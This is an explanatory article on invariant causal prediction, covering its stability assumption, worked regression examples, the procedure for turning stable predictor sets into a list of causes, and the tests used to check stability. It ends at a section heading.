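# Invariant Causal Prediction: Its Stability Assumption, Its Need for a Complete Set of Causes, and Its Limits on Images and Text

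## What problem does invariant causal prediction try to solve?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical method for finding which of several measured variables cause a target variable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced it in 2015 in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The method needs data from several settings, such as different hospitals, countries or years, and looks for predictors whose relation to the target is the same in all of them. It suits cases where nobody can run a randomised experiment. Machine learning researchers have also used the idea to build models that keep working when conditions change.

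### A predictor that fails in a new place

Many predictors are less accurate outside the settings they were trained in. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained an image classifier on photographs from camera traps (fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes) at ten sites in the American Southwest. It named the wrong animal in 19% of new photographs from those sites and 41% of photographs from nine other sites in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar, so that probably does not explain the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, which still left the error at the other sites more than twice as high. Newer models make fewer errors but still do worse at new sites. In a comparison on the same camera traps in *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026), the best model was wrong on about 8% of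 pictures from familiar sites and 16% of pictures from new ones.

The usual illustration of the problem uses cows and camels. Beery and colleagues ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with a score of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture, and for a cow on a beach its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but not cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which a classifier learns to tell cows from camels, using photographs where most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier can reach a low error on these photographs just by sorting green from beige, but it will fail on a cow on sand.

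*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for the cow and camel example. The classifier can use two features, body shape and background colour. In a first batch of photographs, 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. In a second batch, both figures are 70%. If each batch has as many cows as camels, an animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.95 in the first batch and 0.70 in the second. The link between body shape and species is the same in both. If a third batch came from a place where all the cows live on sand and all the camels on grass, a classifier that used only background colour would be wrong every time.

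Ordinary testing tends to miss this, because the test pictures usually come from the same batch as the training pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its predictions depended on marks that differed between hospitals, and pneumonia was also more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. The model seemed to work well as long as the test X-rays came from the same hospitals.

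Training on larger and more varied collections of images has not removed the problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, on pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. Without further training, CLIP was right 74.5% of the time on average, but only 51.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, found similar errors in 15 models that answer questions about pictures, such as the answer "skiing" for a person who is walking with ski poles. OpenAI's o3 was right on 85% of ordinary questions, but on only 50% of questions about synthetic pictures with a misleading object or background. That test was built from questions that another model had already got wrong, so the gap does not show how common such mistakes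 are in everyday use.

### Why regression cannot tell a cause from an effect

Background colour misleads because of the way somebody collected the photographs. A more basic version of the problem turns up in any plain table of numbers where one column is a cause of the target and another is an effect of it. Take four columns in a table about people, and suppose for simplicity that they affect one another like this:

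family income → test score → years of schooling → salary

Each arrow stands for a direct effect. A structural causal model expresses these effects as equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Years of schooling would be a function of the test score, plus noise for everything else that differs between people. If schooling is the target, Y, then the test score is its parent, or direct cause. The ancestors of Y are its direct and indirect causes, here the test score and family income. Salary is a descendant, a variable that Y affects. The predictors, X, are all the measured variables among which we look for the causes of Y. In this table, they are the other three columns.

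Ordinary regression chooses the weights on the predictors that make the average squared error as small as possible. Whether a predictor comes before or after the target plays no part in the calculation. Arjovsky and colleagues work through a very small case, with one cause X₁ and one effect X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

When σ² is 10, the cause differs from Y by noise of variance 10 and the effect by noise of variance only 1, so the effect predicts Y much better. Regressing Y on both gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1), about 0.09, and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), about 0.91.

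These weights are the right ones for prediction as long as nothing changes. But suppose somebody sets X₂ to one million by hand. Y stays where it was, because X₂ has no influence on it, and the regression now predicts a value of around 909,000. (Likewise, doubling a person's salary at forty does not add to the years they spent at school.)

More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose X causes Y, where X is a normal variable with variance 1 and Y is X plus independent normal noise, also of variance 1. Now suppose instead that Y causes X, where Y has variance 2 and X is half of Y plus independent normal noise of variance ½. In both cases X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. For normal variables with mean zero, those three numbers fix the whole joint distribution, so no sample, however large, can show which variable causes the other. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026),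 in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, point out more generally that data from one distribution usually cannot separate a target's causes from variables that are only correlated with it. Some methods can recover the direction from nonlinear relationships or from noise that is not normal, but Peters and colleagues use neither.

What does help is a second setting. If σ² is 20 instead of 10, regression on both variables gives weights of 0.05 and 0.95, where before it gave 0.09 and 0.91. Regression on the effect alone gives 0.95 in the first setting and 0.98 in the second. Regression on the cause alone gives exactly 1 in both. So the cause has a stable relation to the target and the effect does not, and anyone with both data sets could check this without knowing the equations. (ICP in its original form would in fact reject X₁ here too. It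 also requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every setting, and in this example the variance of that noise doubles. Arjovsky and colleagues count this against the method.)

### Environments, interventions and conditional distributions

An environment, E, is a setting that data come from, and the distribution of the data may differ between environments. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples: ten countries, with each row of data marked by country, and economic records divided into blocks of consecutive time. He also considers a much larger collection of environments that nobody has observed yet, such as all other countries or the economy in future years.

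Environments can differ because of interventions, which are outside changes to the equation or the noise of one or more variables. A do-intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, as when a law fixes everyone's salary. A noise intervention keeps the equation and only shifts or stretches its random part, as when a recession makes salaries more uneven. Neither kind changes the equations of the other variables. Peters and colleagues do not require the user to know which variables an intervention changed, or how, which is convenient because nobody could list everything that differs between two countries. They do require that no intervention acts on the target itself.

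ICP compares environments using conditional distributions. The conditional distribution of Y given some predictors describes how Y varies among cases where those predictors have particular values, for instance how years of schooling vary among people with a test score of 60. The notation is P(Y | X_S), where S is a list of predictors and X_S is the variables on that list. The figures 0.95 and 0.70 for the animals on grass are conditional probabilities of species given background. Two countries can have very different amounts of schooling overall because their test scores differ, and still have the same conditional distribution of schooling given the test score.

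### What a test at level α does

Samples differ by chance even when they come from the same distribution, so ICP needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. A hypothesis test is a rule that rejects a claim, called the null hypothesis, only when the data are strong evidence against it. A test is valid at level α, often 0.05, if it rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α.

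In ICP, the null hypothesis is that the conditional distribution of the target given a certain set of predictors is the same in every environment. A set that passes the test may still be unstable to a degree too small for the sample to reveal, because the level α limits only false rejections. For example, a test might reject the fairness of a coin if 100 tosses give fewer than 40 heads or more than 60. A fair coin fails this test about 3.5% of the time, so the test is valid at level 0.05, but a coin that lands heads 55% of the time passes more than four times in five. Passing is therefore weak evidence for the null hypothesis, particularly in a small sample.

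### The idea, and what it is for

For every set of predictors, ICP tests whether the target's conditional distribution given that set is the same in all observed environments. It then reports the predictors that belong to every set that passes.

If no environment changes how the target responds to its direct causes, the full set of those causes should be one of the sets that pass. Any variable that belongs to every passing set must then be a direct cause. Other sets can pass too, as *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) stresses, so ICP keeps only the variables that all the passing sets share. Economists had known since the 1940s that causes give stable relations. According to Bühlmann, Peters and colleagues added the step from stability back to causes. ICP is also a local method, in the terms of *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), because it looks for the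 causes of one target and does not try to draw the arrows among all the other variables.

One use of ICP is to find causes. Bühlmann describes biologists who have measured the activity of 21,326 genes in a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, and want to know how its flowering time would change if they switched off a single gene. A gene whose activity merely rises when the plant flowers may predict flowering very well, but switching it off would not change when the plant flowers. ICP returns a list of causes, and if its assumptions hold, the probability that the list contains a false cause is at most α.

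The other use is prediction in new settings. Bühlmann frames this as choosing the weights b that make the error in the worst environment as small as possible:

minimise over b the maximum over e of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

Here e ranges over all environments, including unseen ones, and the E before the bracket is the average. If the environments can change the predictors by any amount but leave the target's own equation alone, then in a linear model the best choice is to put weight only on the direct causes. As the example with X₂ at one million shows, any weight on an effect can make the error arbitrarily large.

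In the cow and camel example, Gu and colleagues note that leaving out the background is best in the worst case, where the usual pairing never holds, but can reduce accuracy wherever the pairing holds more than half the time. Someone who will only classify photographs like those in the first batch has little reason to give up a clue that is right 95% of the time.

### The data it takes

ICP takes a table in which each row is a case and each column is a named variable. One column is the target, and each row is labeled with its environment. One table that Peters and colleagues use covers 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. It records 13 attributes for each pupil, including test scores, family income and whether the parents finished college, and the target is whether the pupil earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived more or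 less than 10 miles from the nearest four-year college. They could use distance because it came before the degree and cannot be an effect of it. Splitting by later salary would invalidate the method, since salary partly depends on the degree.

Much existing data has lost its environment labels. Arjovsky and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would look alike, which removed the information on what is stable from one writer to the next. With only one environment, ICP identifies no causes. There is nothing to compare, so every set of predictors passes, including the empty set, and therefore no predictor belongs to every passing set.

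The columns also have to represent meaningful features. Gu and colleagues can treat body shape and background colour as variables because they assume somebody has already extracted those features from the photographs. The image files contain only each pixel's colour values.

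## Why should a target's dependence on its causes stay the same across settings?

ICP works only if the stability assumption holds, meaning that the target responds to its direct causes in the same way in every environment. If the assumption is false, ICP may return a wrong or empty list of causes, however large the sample.

### The assumption in symbols

Peters and colleagues state the assumption for a set of predictors that they call S*. In every environment e,

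Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ_S*, εᵉ)

where g is a function and ε is random noise. The function g is the same in every environment, and so is the distribution of the noise. Within each environment the noise is independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors themselves may have any distribution, and it may change from one environment to the next.

In the schooling example, S* contains only the test score, and the noise stands for health, luck and everything else that affects how long a pupil stays at school. The assumption then requires only that pupils who score 60 have the same chance of completing 12 years in any two countries. It does not require that a particular pupil would have had the same luck in the other country, which nobody could check because each pupil appears in only one country's data.

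Peters and colleagues mostly work with a linear version:

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

Here μ is a constant, γ* contains one weight per predictor, and S* is the set of predictors with nonzero weights. The constant, the weights and the noise distribution must be the same in every environment.

The general form holds if and only if the conditional distribution P(Y | X_S*) is the same in every environment. If g and the noise do not change, then the same values of the predictors always give the same distribution of Y. Conversely, suppose the conditional distributions match. Let ε be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let g(x, ε) be the level that a fraction ε of the targets fall below when the predictors equal x. For example, if the predictor is a score of 60 and ε = 0.5, then g(x, ε) is the median years of schooling among pupils who scored 60. This g and ε reproduce the conditional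 distribution exactly and are the same in every environment.

We can also treat the environment E as a variable. The assumption is then that Y is independent of E given X_S*. For example, once you know a pupil's test score, the pupil's country gives no further information about their schooling. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) uses this form because it also covers curved relationships and environments that vary continuously, such as time.

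None of these versions includes the word "cause", which Peters and colleagues left out on purpose to keep the assumption purely mathematical. In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption without any causal interpretation and use it to choose predictors that should still work in a new hospital.

### Why the direct causes satisfy it

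The link to causes comes from the structural causal model. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025) first assume that the target's distribution, given some set of predictors, is stable across environments. They then add a more specific assumption, that the target's structural equation is the same in every environment. The second assumption implies the first, with the target's parents (its direct causes) as the stable set.

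The argument is short. The equation for the target is Y = f(parents of Y, noise). Suppose the environments differ only through interventions on other variables, which leave f and the noise in Y alone. Now take only the cases where the parents have some particular value x. In these cases Y equals f(x, noise), so for any range of values A,

P_e(Y in A | parents = x) = P(f(x, noise) in A)

The environment e does not appear on the right-hand side, so the left-hand side cannot depend on it. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, but it requires the noise to be independent of the parents. Otherwise, selecting cases with parents equal to x could also select cases with unusual noise, more so in some environments than in others.

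*What Environment Invariance Identifies* notes that changes elsewhere can even alter the arrows among the other variables, as long as they add no arrow into Y.

The same argument does not work for indirect causes. Suppose one country gives poor families free tutoring, so family income matters less for test scores there. Pupils from poor families then score higher, and stay at school longer, than equally poor pupils in another country. Schooling at a given family income therefore differs between the two countries, although schooling at a given test score does not. Leaving out one of several direct causes can have a similar effect.

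Peters and colleagues give an example of stability from measurements of yeast genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in strains where researchers had deleted some other gene than in ordinary yeast. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two groups. This fits the idea that the deletions affected YMR321C through YPL273W, but does not prove it.

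### From autonomy to invariant prediction

Economists came to this idea because formulas fitted to past data often broke down when conditions changed. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the term "autonomous", which he took from Ragnar Frisch, for relations that still hold after such changes. He compared the economy to a car. By testing a car on a flat, dry road, you could work out very accurately how its top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. That would be enough to drive at a chosen speed, but the relation would fail as soon as some part of the car changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo considered a relation more autonomous the more kinds of change it could hold under. He offered no procedure for finding autonomous relations and thought it took intuition and knowledge of the facts.

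Later writers often spoke of modularity, meaning that one equation in a system can change while the others stay the same. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) treats autonomy, modularity and invariance as names for one principle. It adds that a relation can be invariant to some changes and not others, so it makes little sense to call a relation stable without saying which changes it is stable under.

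The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, however, argues in *Modularity* that a system can be causal without being modular. Economic policy is a plausible example. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* cites the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that people can adapt their behaviour to a new policy, so a relation estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. But ICP does not need full modularity. Changing one of the other equations may alter the rest, as long as the target's equation stays the same under the changes that actually took place between the environments. Cartwright's objection matters for ICP when the target's equation is one of those that change along with another.

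Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, use the word "stability" for a related condition in medicine. Their example is a drug that prevents blood clots, whose dose doctors adjust after each blood test. Suppose we have records of ordinary practice and want to know how patients would fare under a fixed rule for the dose. The problem has "simple stability" if each new measurement, given everything already recorded about the patient and the treatment, has the same distribution under the rule as under ordinary practice. These two "regimes" correspond to environments in ICP, though ICP requires stability only in the target rather than in every measurement. If simple stability holds, and the records include the kinds of treatment that the rule would call for, we can calculate the rule's results without trying it on anybody.

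All of these researchers start from a relation they have reason to think is causal and conclude that it will remain stable. Peters and colleagues instead inferred causation from stability. Bühlmann suggests that nobody did this earlier because stability is much easier to detect in today's large data sets. This inference is less secure than the original one. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* shows that a stable set can lack some of the target's parents or contain its descendants if the environments do not differ in the right ways.

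### What the assumption rules out

Heinze-Deml and colleagues require the environment variable to be neither a parent nor a descendant of the target. Some ways of breaking this rule are easy to miss.

The stability assumption fails most obviously when an environment intervenes on the target itself. If one country makes school compulsory until 18, pupils with low scores stay in school longer there than pupils with the same scores elsewhere. Peters and colleagues show that when environments act directly on the target, no set of predictors is stable unless some effects cancel exactly. With enough data, ICP then returns an empty list, which is uninformative but contains no false causes.

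In a laboratory, researchers can more easily tell whether anyone has intervened on the target. Each altered yeast strain lacks one known gene, so when Peters and colleagues look for the causes of a gene's activity, they leave out the strain that lacks that gene. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) lists several other studies of gene experiments that assume fixed mechanisms, and suggests that the assumption is therefore relevant in practice. However, the fact that many researchers make this assumption is not much evidence that it is true. Deleting one gene can have side effects on others, possibly including the target.

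The target's mechanism can change for purely administrative reasons. Suppose the target is whether a patient has a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and the predictors are age, weight and salt intake. One hospital diagnoses it at a reading of 140 and another at 130. Patients with a reading of 135 get the diagnosis only at the second hospital, so the chance of a diagnosis given age, weight and salt intake differs between the hospitals, even if their patients' bodies work the same way. Using the blood pressure reading as the target would avoid this. The same problem could affect almost any target that depends on judgement, such as a school grade or a credit rating.

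People may also react to the intervention itself. Dawid and Didelez imagine an experiment that gives some pupils extra tutoring at home. The tutoring brings new procedures and expectations into the family, which would probably be different if the pupil had asked for it, and perhaps different again if the parents had. The same hours of tutoring could therefore have different effects in the three cases.

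Defining the environments by the target or its effects is also a mistake. Suppose someone splits the people in the schooling table into those who earn more than the median salary and those who earn less. Among people with the same test score, the better-paid group tends to have more schooling, because schooling raises pay. The distribution of schooling given the test score therefore differs between the groups, and the true cause fails the invariance test. If salary is also a predictor, ICP wrongly reports it as a cause of schooling. Salary alone determines the group, so among people with the same salary, the split adds no information. Salary therefore passes by itself, and no set without salary passes. A less obvious version of this mistake would be to study the causes of lung cancer with a cancer centre as one of the environments, since many of its patients are there because they have the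 disease.

Finally, the environment must not affect the target except through the predictors in S*. Heinze-Deml and colleagues study why some countries have higher birth rates than others, using continents as environments and nine predictors, among them infant mortality, income per person and the share of people who live in cities. Birth rates obviously do not decide which continent a country is on. But the continent might affect birth rates through something that is not in the table, such as ideas about family size, and the paper concedes that its choices here are debatable. The study of American pupils has a similar weak point. Peters and colleagues assume that distance to the nearest college has no direct effect on whether a pupil earns a degree, but a pupil who lives nearby can save money by staying at home, which might make finishing more likely at any given test score and family income.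 Splitting the data by an unmeasured cause of the target breaks the assumption in the same way. (There is a weaker form of invariance that tolerates some hidden causes, which a later section describes.)

The assumption also excludes feedback that involves the target. If pupils take the test late in their school years, more schooling may raise their scores, and a high score may encourage them to stay in school longer. The noise in the score then affects schooling, so that noise is no longer independent of schooling.

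### How it differs from covariate shift

Machine learning researchers often assume covariate shift, where the distribution of the predictors changes but the distribution of the target given *all* the predictors stays the same. ICP assumes only that the distribution of the target given some subset of the predictors stays the same.

The difference is easiest to see in a formula that Wu and colleagues use. Under ICP's assumption, the joint distribution in environment e is

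P_e(X, Y) = P_e(X_S*) × P(Y | X_S*) × P_e(other predictors | X_S*, Y)

Only P(Y | X_S*) has to be the same everywhere. How the other predictors depend on the target can change, so salary can depend strongly on schooling in one country and weakly in another. Covariate shift does not generally allow this, because a change in how an effect depends on the target usually changes how that effect predicts the target.

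For example, suppose X₁ is a cause of Y, and Y equals X₁ plus normal noise of variance 1. Suppose also that X₂ is an effect of Y, equal to Y plus normal noise whose variance is 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. All the noise is independent.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on X₁, using X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Weights on X₁ and X₂, using both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
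| Average squared error, using X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error, using both with A's weights | 0.5 | 1.25 |

ICP's assumption holds here with X₁ as the stable set, but the covariate shift assumption does not. The rule learned in A from both variables predicts twice as well as the cause alone in A, but worse in B. A common remedy for covariate shift gives more weight to training cases that resemble those in the new environment. This would not help here, because cases with the same X₁ and X₂ have different distributions of Y in A and B.

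If the predictors are exactly the target's direct causes, S* is the full set of predictors and the two assumptions are the same. They differ when some predictors are effects of the target, and it is often unclear from observational data which ones are.

### Allowing a few exceptions

With many environments, it may be unrealistic to assume that the target's mechanism is the same in all of them. Peters and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, that interventions on the target occurred in at most V environments. The user picks V, which should be much smaller than the total number of environments, but doesn't need to know which environments had these interventions.

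A set of predictors now passes if the target's conditional distribution is the same in all but at most V environments. With ten countries and V = 2, the method rejects a set only if the test rejects it in all 45 possible groups of eight countries and in every larger group. The error guarantee still holds because at least one of these groups contains no country with an altered target, and in that group the test wrongly rejects the direct causes with probability at most α.

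The relaxation also lets wrong sets pass more easily, because an effect of the target only has to look stable in eight of the ten countries. When more sets pass, fewer predictors belong to all of them, so ICP reports fewer causes. The relaxation is useless with only two environments, because setting V to 1 means a single environment can remain, so every set passes and ICP reports no causes.

*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) replaces the fixed limit with probabilities. In its model, each mechanism has its own probability of changing in a new setting, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). This suits social surveys, where some relations are probably more durable than others. But the model also assumes that mechanisms change independently, which would be wrong if, for example, a single reform altered both schools and the job market.

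### What data can refute and what they cannot confirm

Data can count against the stability assumption. If S* exists, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α, so if ICP rejects every set of predictors, at least one assumption is probably false, though the rejection doesn't show which. There may have been an intervention on the target, a cause may be missing from the table, or the relationship may be nonlinear where the test assumed it was linear.

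Data cannot confirm the assumption in the same way. One reason is that the comparison covers only values that occur in more than one environment, a restriction that *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* includes in its definition. If all the scores in one country are below 50 and all those in another are above 60, there are no pupils with the same score to compare across the two countries. A linear model will still produce an answer by extending a straight line across the gap, but that answer is reliable only if the relationship really is linear there.

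The test also covers only the environments in the data. Bühlmann stresses this because prediction in new settings needs stability in environments that nobody has observed. Haavelmo had similarly noted that a relation may have persisted only because nothing has disturbed it yet. Ten test drives on flat, dry roads would all give the same relation between throttle and speed, but they wouldn't show what happens on a hill. Dawid and Didelez point out that no amount of data from a single regime can establish stability, because stability is a relation between regimes.

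Even perfect stability would not prove that the stable predictors are causes. In the split by salary, the relation between salary and schooling is perfectly stable across the two groups, even though salary is an effect of schooling. To rule this out, the user has to know how the environments came about, in particular that the target did not affect them and that they did not act on it directly. Peters and colleagues think that researchers can often check whether anyone intervened on the target. That is plausible for yeast strains with one known deletion each. For hospitals or countries, it would mean finding out, for example, whether they all used the same diagnostic rule.

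## How does the method turn stability into a list of causes, and when is the list complete?

ICP's list of causes rarely contains a false one but often leaves out true ones. How many it leaves out depends largely on what changed between the environments.

### The procedure

Peters and colleagues set out the method in three steps:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, test at level α whether P(Y | X_S) is the same in all environments.
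2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Report the intersection of the kept subsets, meaning the variables that belong to all of them.

Ŝ denotes this list, and the hat marks an estimate from data. If the test rejects every subset, Peters and colleagues report an empty list.

Two predictors have 4 subsets and 13 predictors have 8,192 (a later section covers the difficulty of testing so many). The user can stop early if the empty set passes or if two kept subsets have no variable in common, because then no variable can belong to every kept subset.

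ICP also estimates how strong the effects are. For each kept subset, it regresses Y on that subset using pooled data from all environments, and computes a confidence interval for each weight. Variables outside the subset get a weight of zero. The final interval for a variable is the union of its intervals from all the kept subsets.

### An example with three variables

We can see how this works with the system from the comparison with covariate shift, in which Y has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

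- Y = X₁ + ε_Y
- X₂ = Y + ε₂

In environment 1, X₁ and the two noise terms are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1. In environment 2, the variances of X₁ and ε₂ both rise to 4. The equation for Y and the distribution of its noise do not change.

Assume for now that we have unlimited data, so chance plays no part. Since everything is normal with mean zero, a set is stable exactly when the regression weights and the residual variance (the variance of Y that the regression leaves unexplained) are the same in both environments. There are four sets to check:

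- **The empty set.** With no predictors, we just compare Y itself. Its variance is Var(X₁) + 1, which is 2 in environment 1 and 5 in environment 2. The empty set fails.
- **{X₁}.** The weight is 1 in both environments and the residual is ε_Y, with variance 1 in both. This set passes.
- **{X₂}.** The weight is Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(ε₂)), which is 2/3 and then 5/9. This set fails.
- **{X₁, X₂}.** Once we know X₁, the difference X₂ − X₁ equals ε_Y + ε₂, which is a noisy measurement of ε_Y. The best estimate of ε_Y is that difference times 1/(1 + Var(ε₂)), so times 1/2 in environment 1 and 1/5 in environment 2. This gives the same weights on X₁ and X₂ as before, 0.5 and 0.5, then 0.8 and 0.2, so this set fails too.

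Only {X₁} passes, so ICP reports X₁, which is the complete list of causes. The table shows what happens if environment 2 shifts only one of the two variables.

| Set | X₁ and ε₂ both shift | Only X₁ shifts | Only ε₂ shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set (variance of Y) | 2, then 5: fails | 2, then 5: fails | 2, then 2: passes |
| {X₁} (weight) | 1, then 1: passes | 1, then 1: passes | 1, then 1: passes |
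| {X₂} (weight) | 2/3, then 5/9: fails | 2/3, then 5/6: fails | 2/3, then 1/3: fails |
| {X₁, X₂} (weights) | 0.5 and 0.5, then 0.8 and 0.2: fails | 0.5 and 0.5 both times: passes | 0.5 and 0.5, then 0.8 and 0.2: fails |
| ICP reports | X₁ | X₁ | nothing |

If only X₁ shifts, {X₁, X₂} passes even though X₂ is an effect of Y, because X₂'s relation to Y has not changed. ICP still leaves X₂ out because {X₁} also passes on its own. The remaining uncertainty shows in the intervals, which run from 0.5 to 1 for X₁ and from 0 to 0.5 for X₂. Gu and colleagues describe another family of methods, which add a penalty for instability to ordinary regression. With enough data, these methods find every cause, but they can also keep effects whose relation to Y is the same in every environment, and here they would keep X₂.

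If only ε₂ shifts, ICP reports no causes. The distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes. X₁ is still a cause of Y, and {X₁} passes too, but nothing in the data favors it over the empty set.

### Why the list rarely contains a false cause

Real samples are limited, so the test will sometimes be wrong. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP still reports a false cause with probability at most α.

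Let S* be the set of direct causes. Under the stability assumption, the null hypothesis is true for S*, so a valid test rejects S* with probability at most α. If the test doesn't reject S*, then S* is one of the kept subsets. Every variable in Ŝ belongs to all the kept subsets, so it belongs to S*. Therefore

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test keeps S*) ≥ 1 − α

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The intervals for the weights have a slightly weaker guarantee. They can go wrong if the test rejects S*, or if the interval computed from S* misses the true weights. Each has probability at most α, so the intervals cover the true weights with probability at least 1 − 2α.

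The proof needs no correction for the number of tests because the guarantee depends only on the test of S*, even though the user doesn't know which of the 8,192 tests that is. Running that many tests at the 0.05 level should produce some false rejections, and the usual remedy is to make each test stricter. In ICP, however, errors in the other tests cannot add a variable outside S* to Ŝ as long as S* passes. Wrongly rejecting another stable set may enlarge Ŝ, but only within S*, and wrongly keeping an unstable set can only shrink it.

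Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, show the same thing by giving each variable a p-value, which is the smallest level at which a test would reject. A variable's p-value is the largest p-value among the sets that omit it. Suppose a sample from the example gives p-values of 0.001 for the empty set, 0.40 for {X₁}, 0.002 for {X₂} and 0.01 for {X₁, X₂}. The sets that omit X₁ are the empty set and {X₂}, so its p-value is 0.002. The sets that omit X₂ are the empty set and {X₁}, so its p-value is 0.40. Reporting every variable with a p-value of at most α gives the same list as ICP. If a variable is not a cause, S* is one of the sets that omit it, so its p-value is at least as large as that of S*. This holds for all the non-causes at once, so none of them can be listed unless the p-value of S* is at most α.

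(Li and Goeman handle one case differently. If the test rejects every set, they report all the variables, since no passing set omits any of them. The guarantee still holds, because this can only happen if the test rejects S*. But rejecting everything is often a sign that an assumption has failed, so the empty list seems the safer choice in practice.)

The true error rate can be well below α, because ICP reports a false cause only if the test rejects S* and all the sets it accepts share a variable that is not a cause. Peters and colleagues drew 1,000 data sets from each of 100 random linear systems. ICP's rate of false reports stayed at or below the intended 0.05, often well below, while every competing method's rate reached 0.4 or more in some systems. ICP was the best method for finding the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, while LiNGAM, which relies on non-normal noise,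 was best in 54.

After all, a procedure that always returned an empty list would satisfy the guarantee too.

### Testing whether a set is stable

The proof works with any valid test. Peters and colleagues propose two for linear models.

The first compares regression weights. For each environment e, it fits a regression of Y on X_S to the data from all the other environments and uses it to predict Y in e. If the set is stable, the prediction errors should be no larger than the noise and the uncertainty in the fitted weights would suggest. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, turns this into a p-value. Let D be the list of the nₑ prediction errors in environment e. If the noise is normal and the set is stable, then

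Dᵀ Σ⁻¹ D / (σ̂² nₑ)

follows an F distribution with nₑ and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. Here σ̂² is the noise variance estimated from the other environments, n₋ₑ is the number of cases in them, |S| is the number of predictors in the set, and Σ accounts for the uncertainty in the fitted weights. The procedure rejects the set if any environment has a p-value below α divided by the number of environments. This is a correction for multiple tests, but only for the several tests of one set. It does not depend on the number of sets.

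The other, faster test fits a single regression to the pooled data from all environments and compares the residuals. For each environment, a t-test checks whether the residuals have the same mean there as elsewhere, and an F-test checks whether they have the same variance. After a correction for the number of environments, the p-value of the set is twice the smaller of the two results. This test is approximate because it ignores the sampling error in the fitted weights. It extends easily to targets with two values, such as whether a pupil earned a degree.

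Comparing only residuals can miss a change in the weights, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Suppose Y rises by 0.5 for each unit of X in one environment and by 1.5 in the other, and the environments are otherwise alike and equally large. The pooled regression has a slope of 1, and its residuals have mean zero and the same variance in both environments, so the set passes the faster test. The Chow test would detect the difference in slopes in a large enough sample. Wrongly passing a set can shorten the list of causes but cannot add a false one, as long as S* passes.

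It is more serious when the test rejects S* too often. Heinze-Deml and colleagues show how a linear test can do this when the real relationship is curved:

- Y = X₁ + ½X₁² + noise
- X₂ = Y + ½X₁² − X₁ + noise

The average of X₁ differs between environments, and the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on where the data lie, so the linear test rejects {X₁}, the true set of causes. We can estimate Y as X₁ + ½X₁² from the cause and as X₂ − ½X₁² + X₁ from the effect. Both noise terms have the same variance, so the two estimates are equally reliable and the best prediction is their average, X₁ + ½X₂. The curved parts cancel, so {X₁, X₂} passes the test, and no other set does. ICP then reports X₂ as a cause, and a larger sample does not correct the error. This is probably rare, because the functions have to match very closely, but it shows that the guarantee depends on using the right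 kind of test.

For nonlinear relationships, Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six tests of whether Y is independent of the environment given X_S. The test that performed best across their simulations fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. No conditional independence test can be both valid and useful without assumptions about the data, so nonlinear ICP cannot guarantee an exact error rate in general.

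*What Environment Invariance Identifies* reports simulations of such tests at a nominal level of 0.05. One plausible design rejected the true causes 49% of the time in a linear system, and another rejected them every time. This happens because interventions move the predictors, so cases from different environments often have quite different predictor values. A test that adjusts for those values only roughly will register the difference as a change in how Y responds. The paper's preferred design rejected the true causes 6% to 9% of the time.

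### Which interventions reveal which causes

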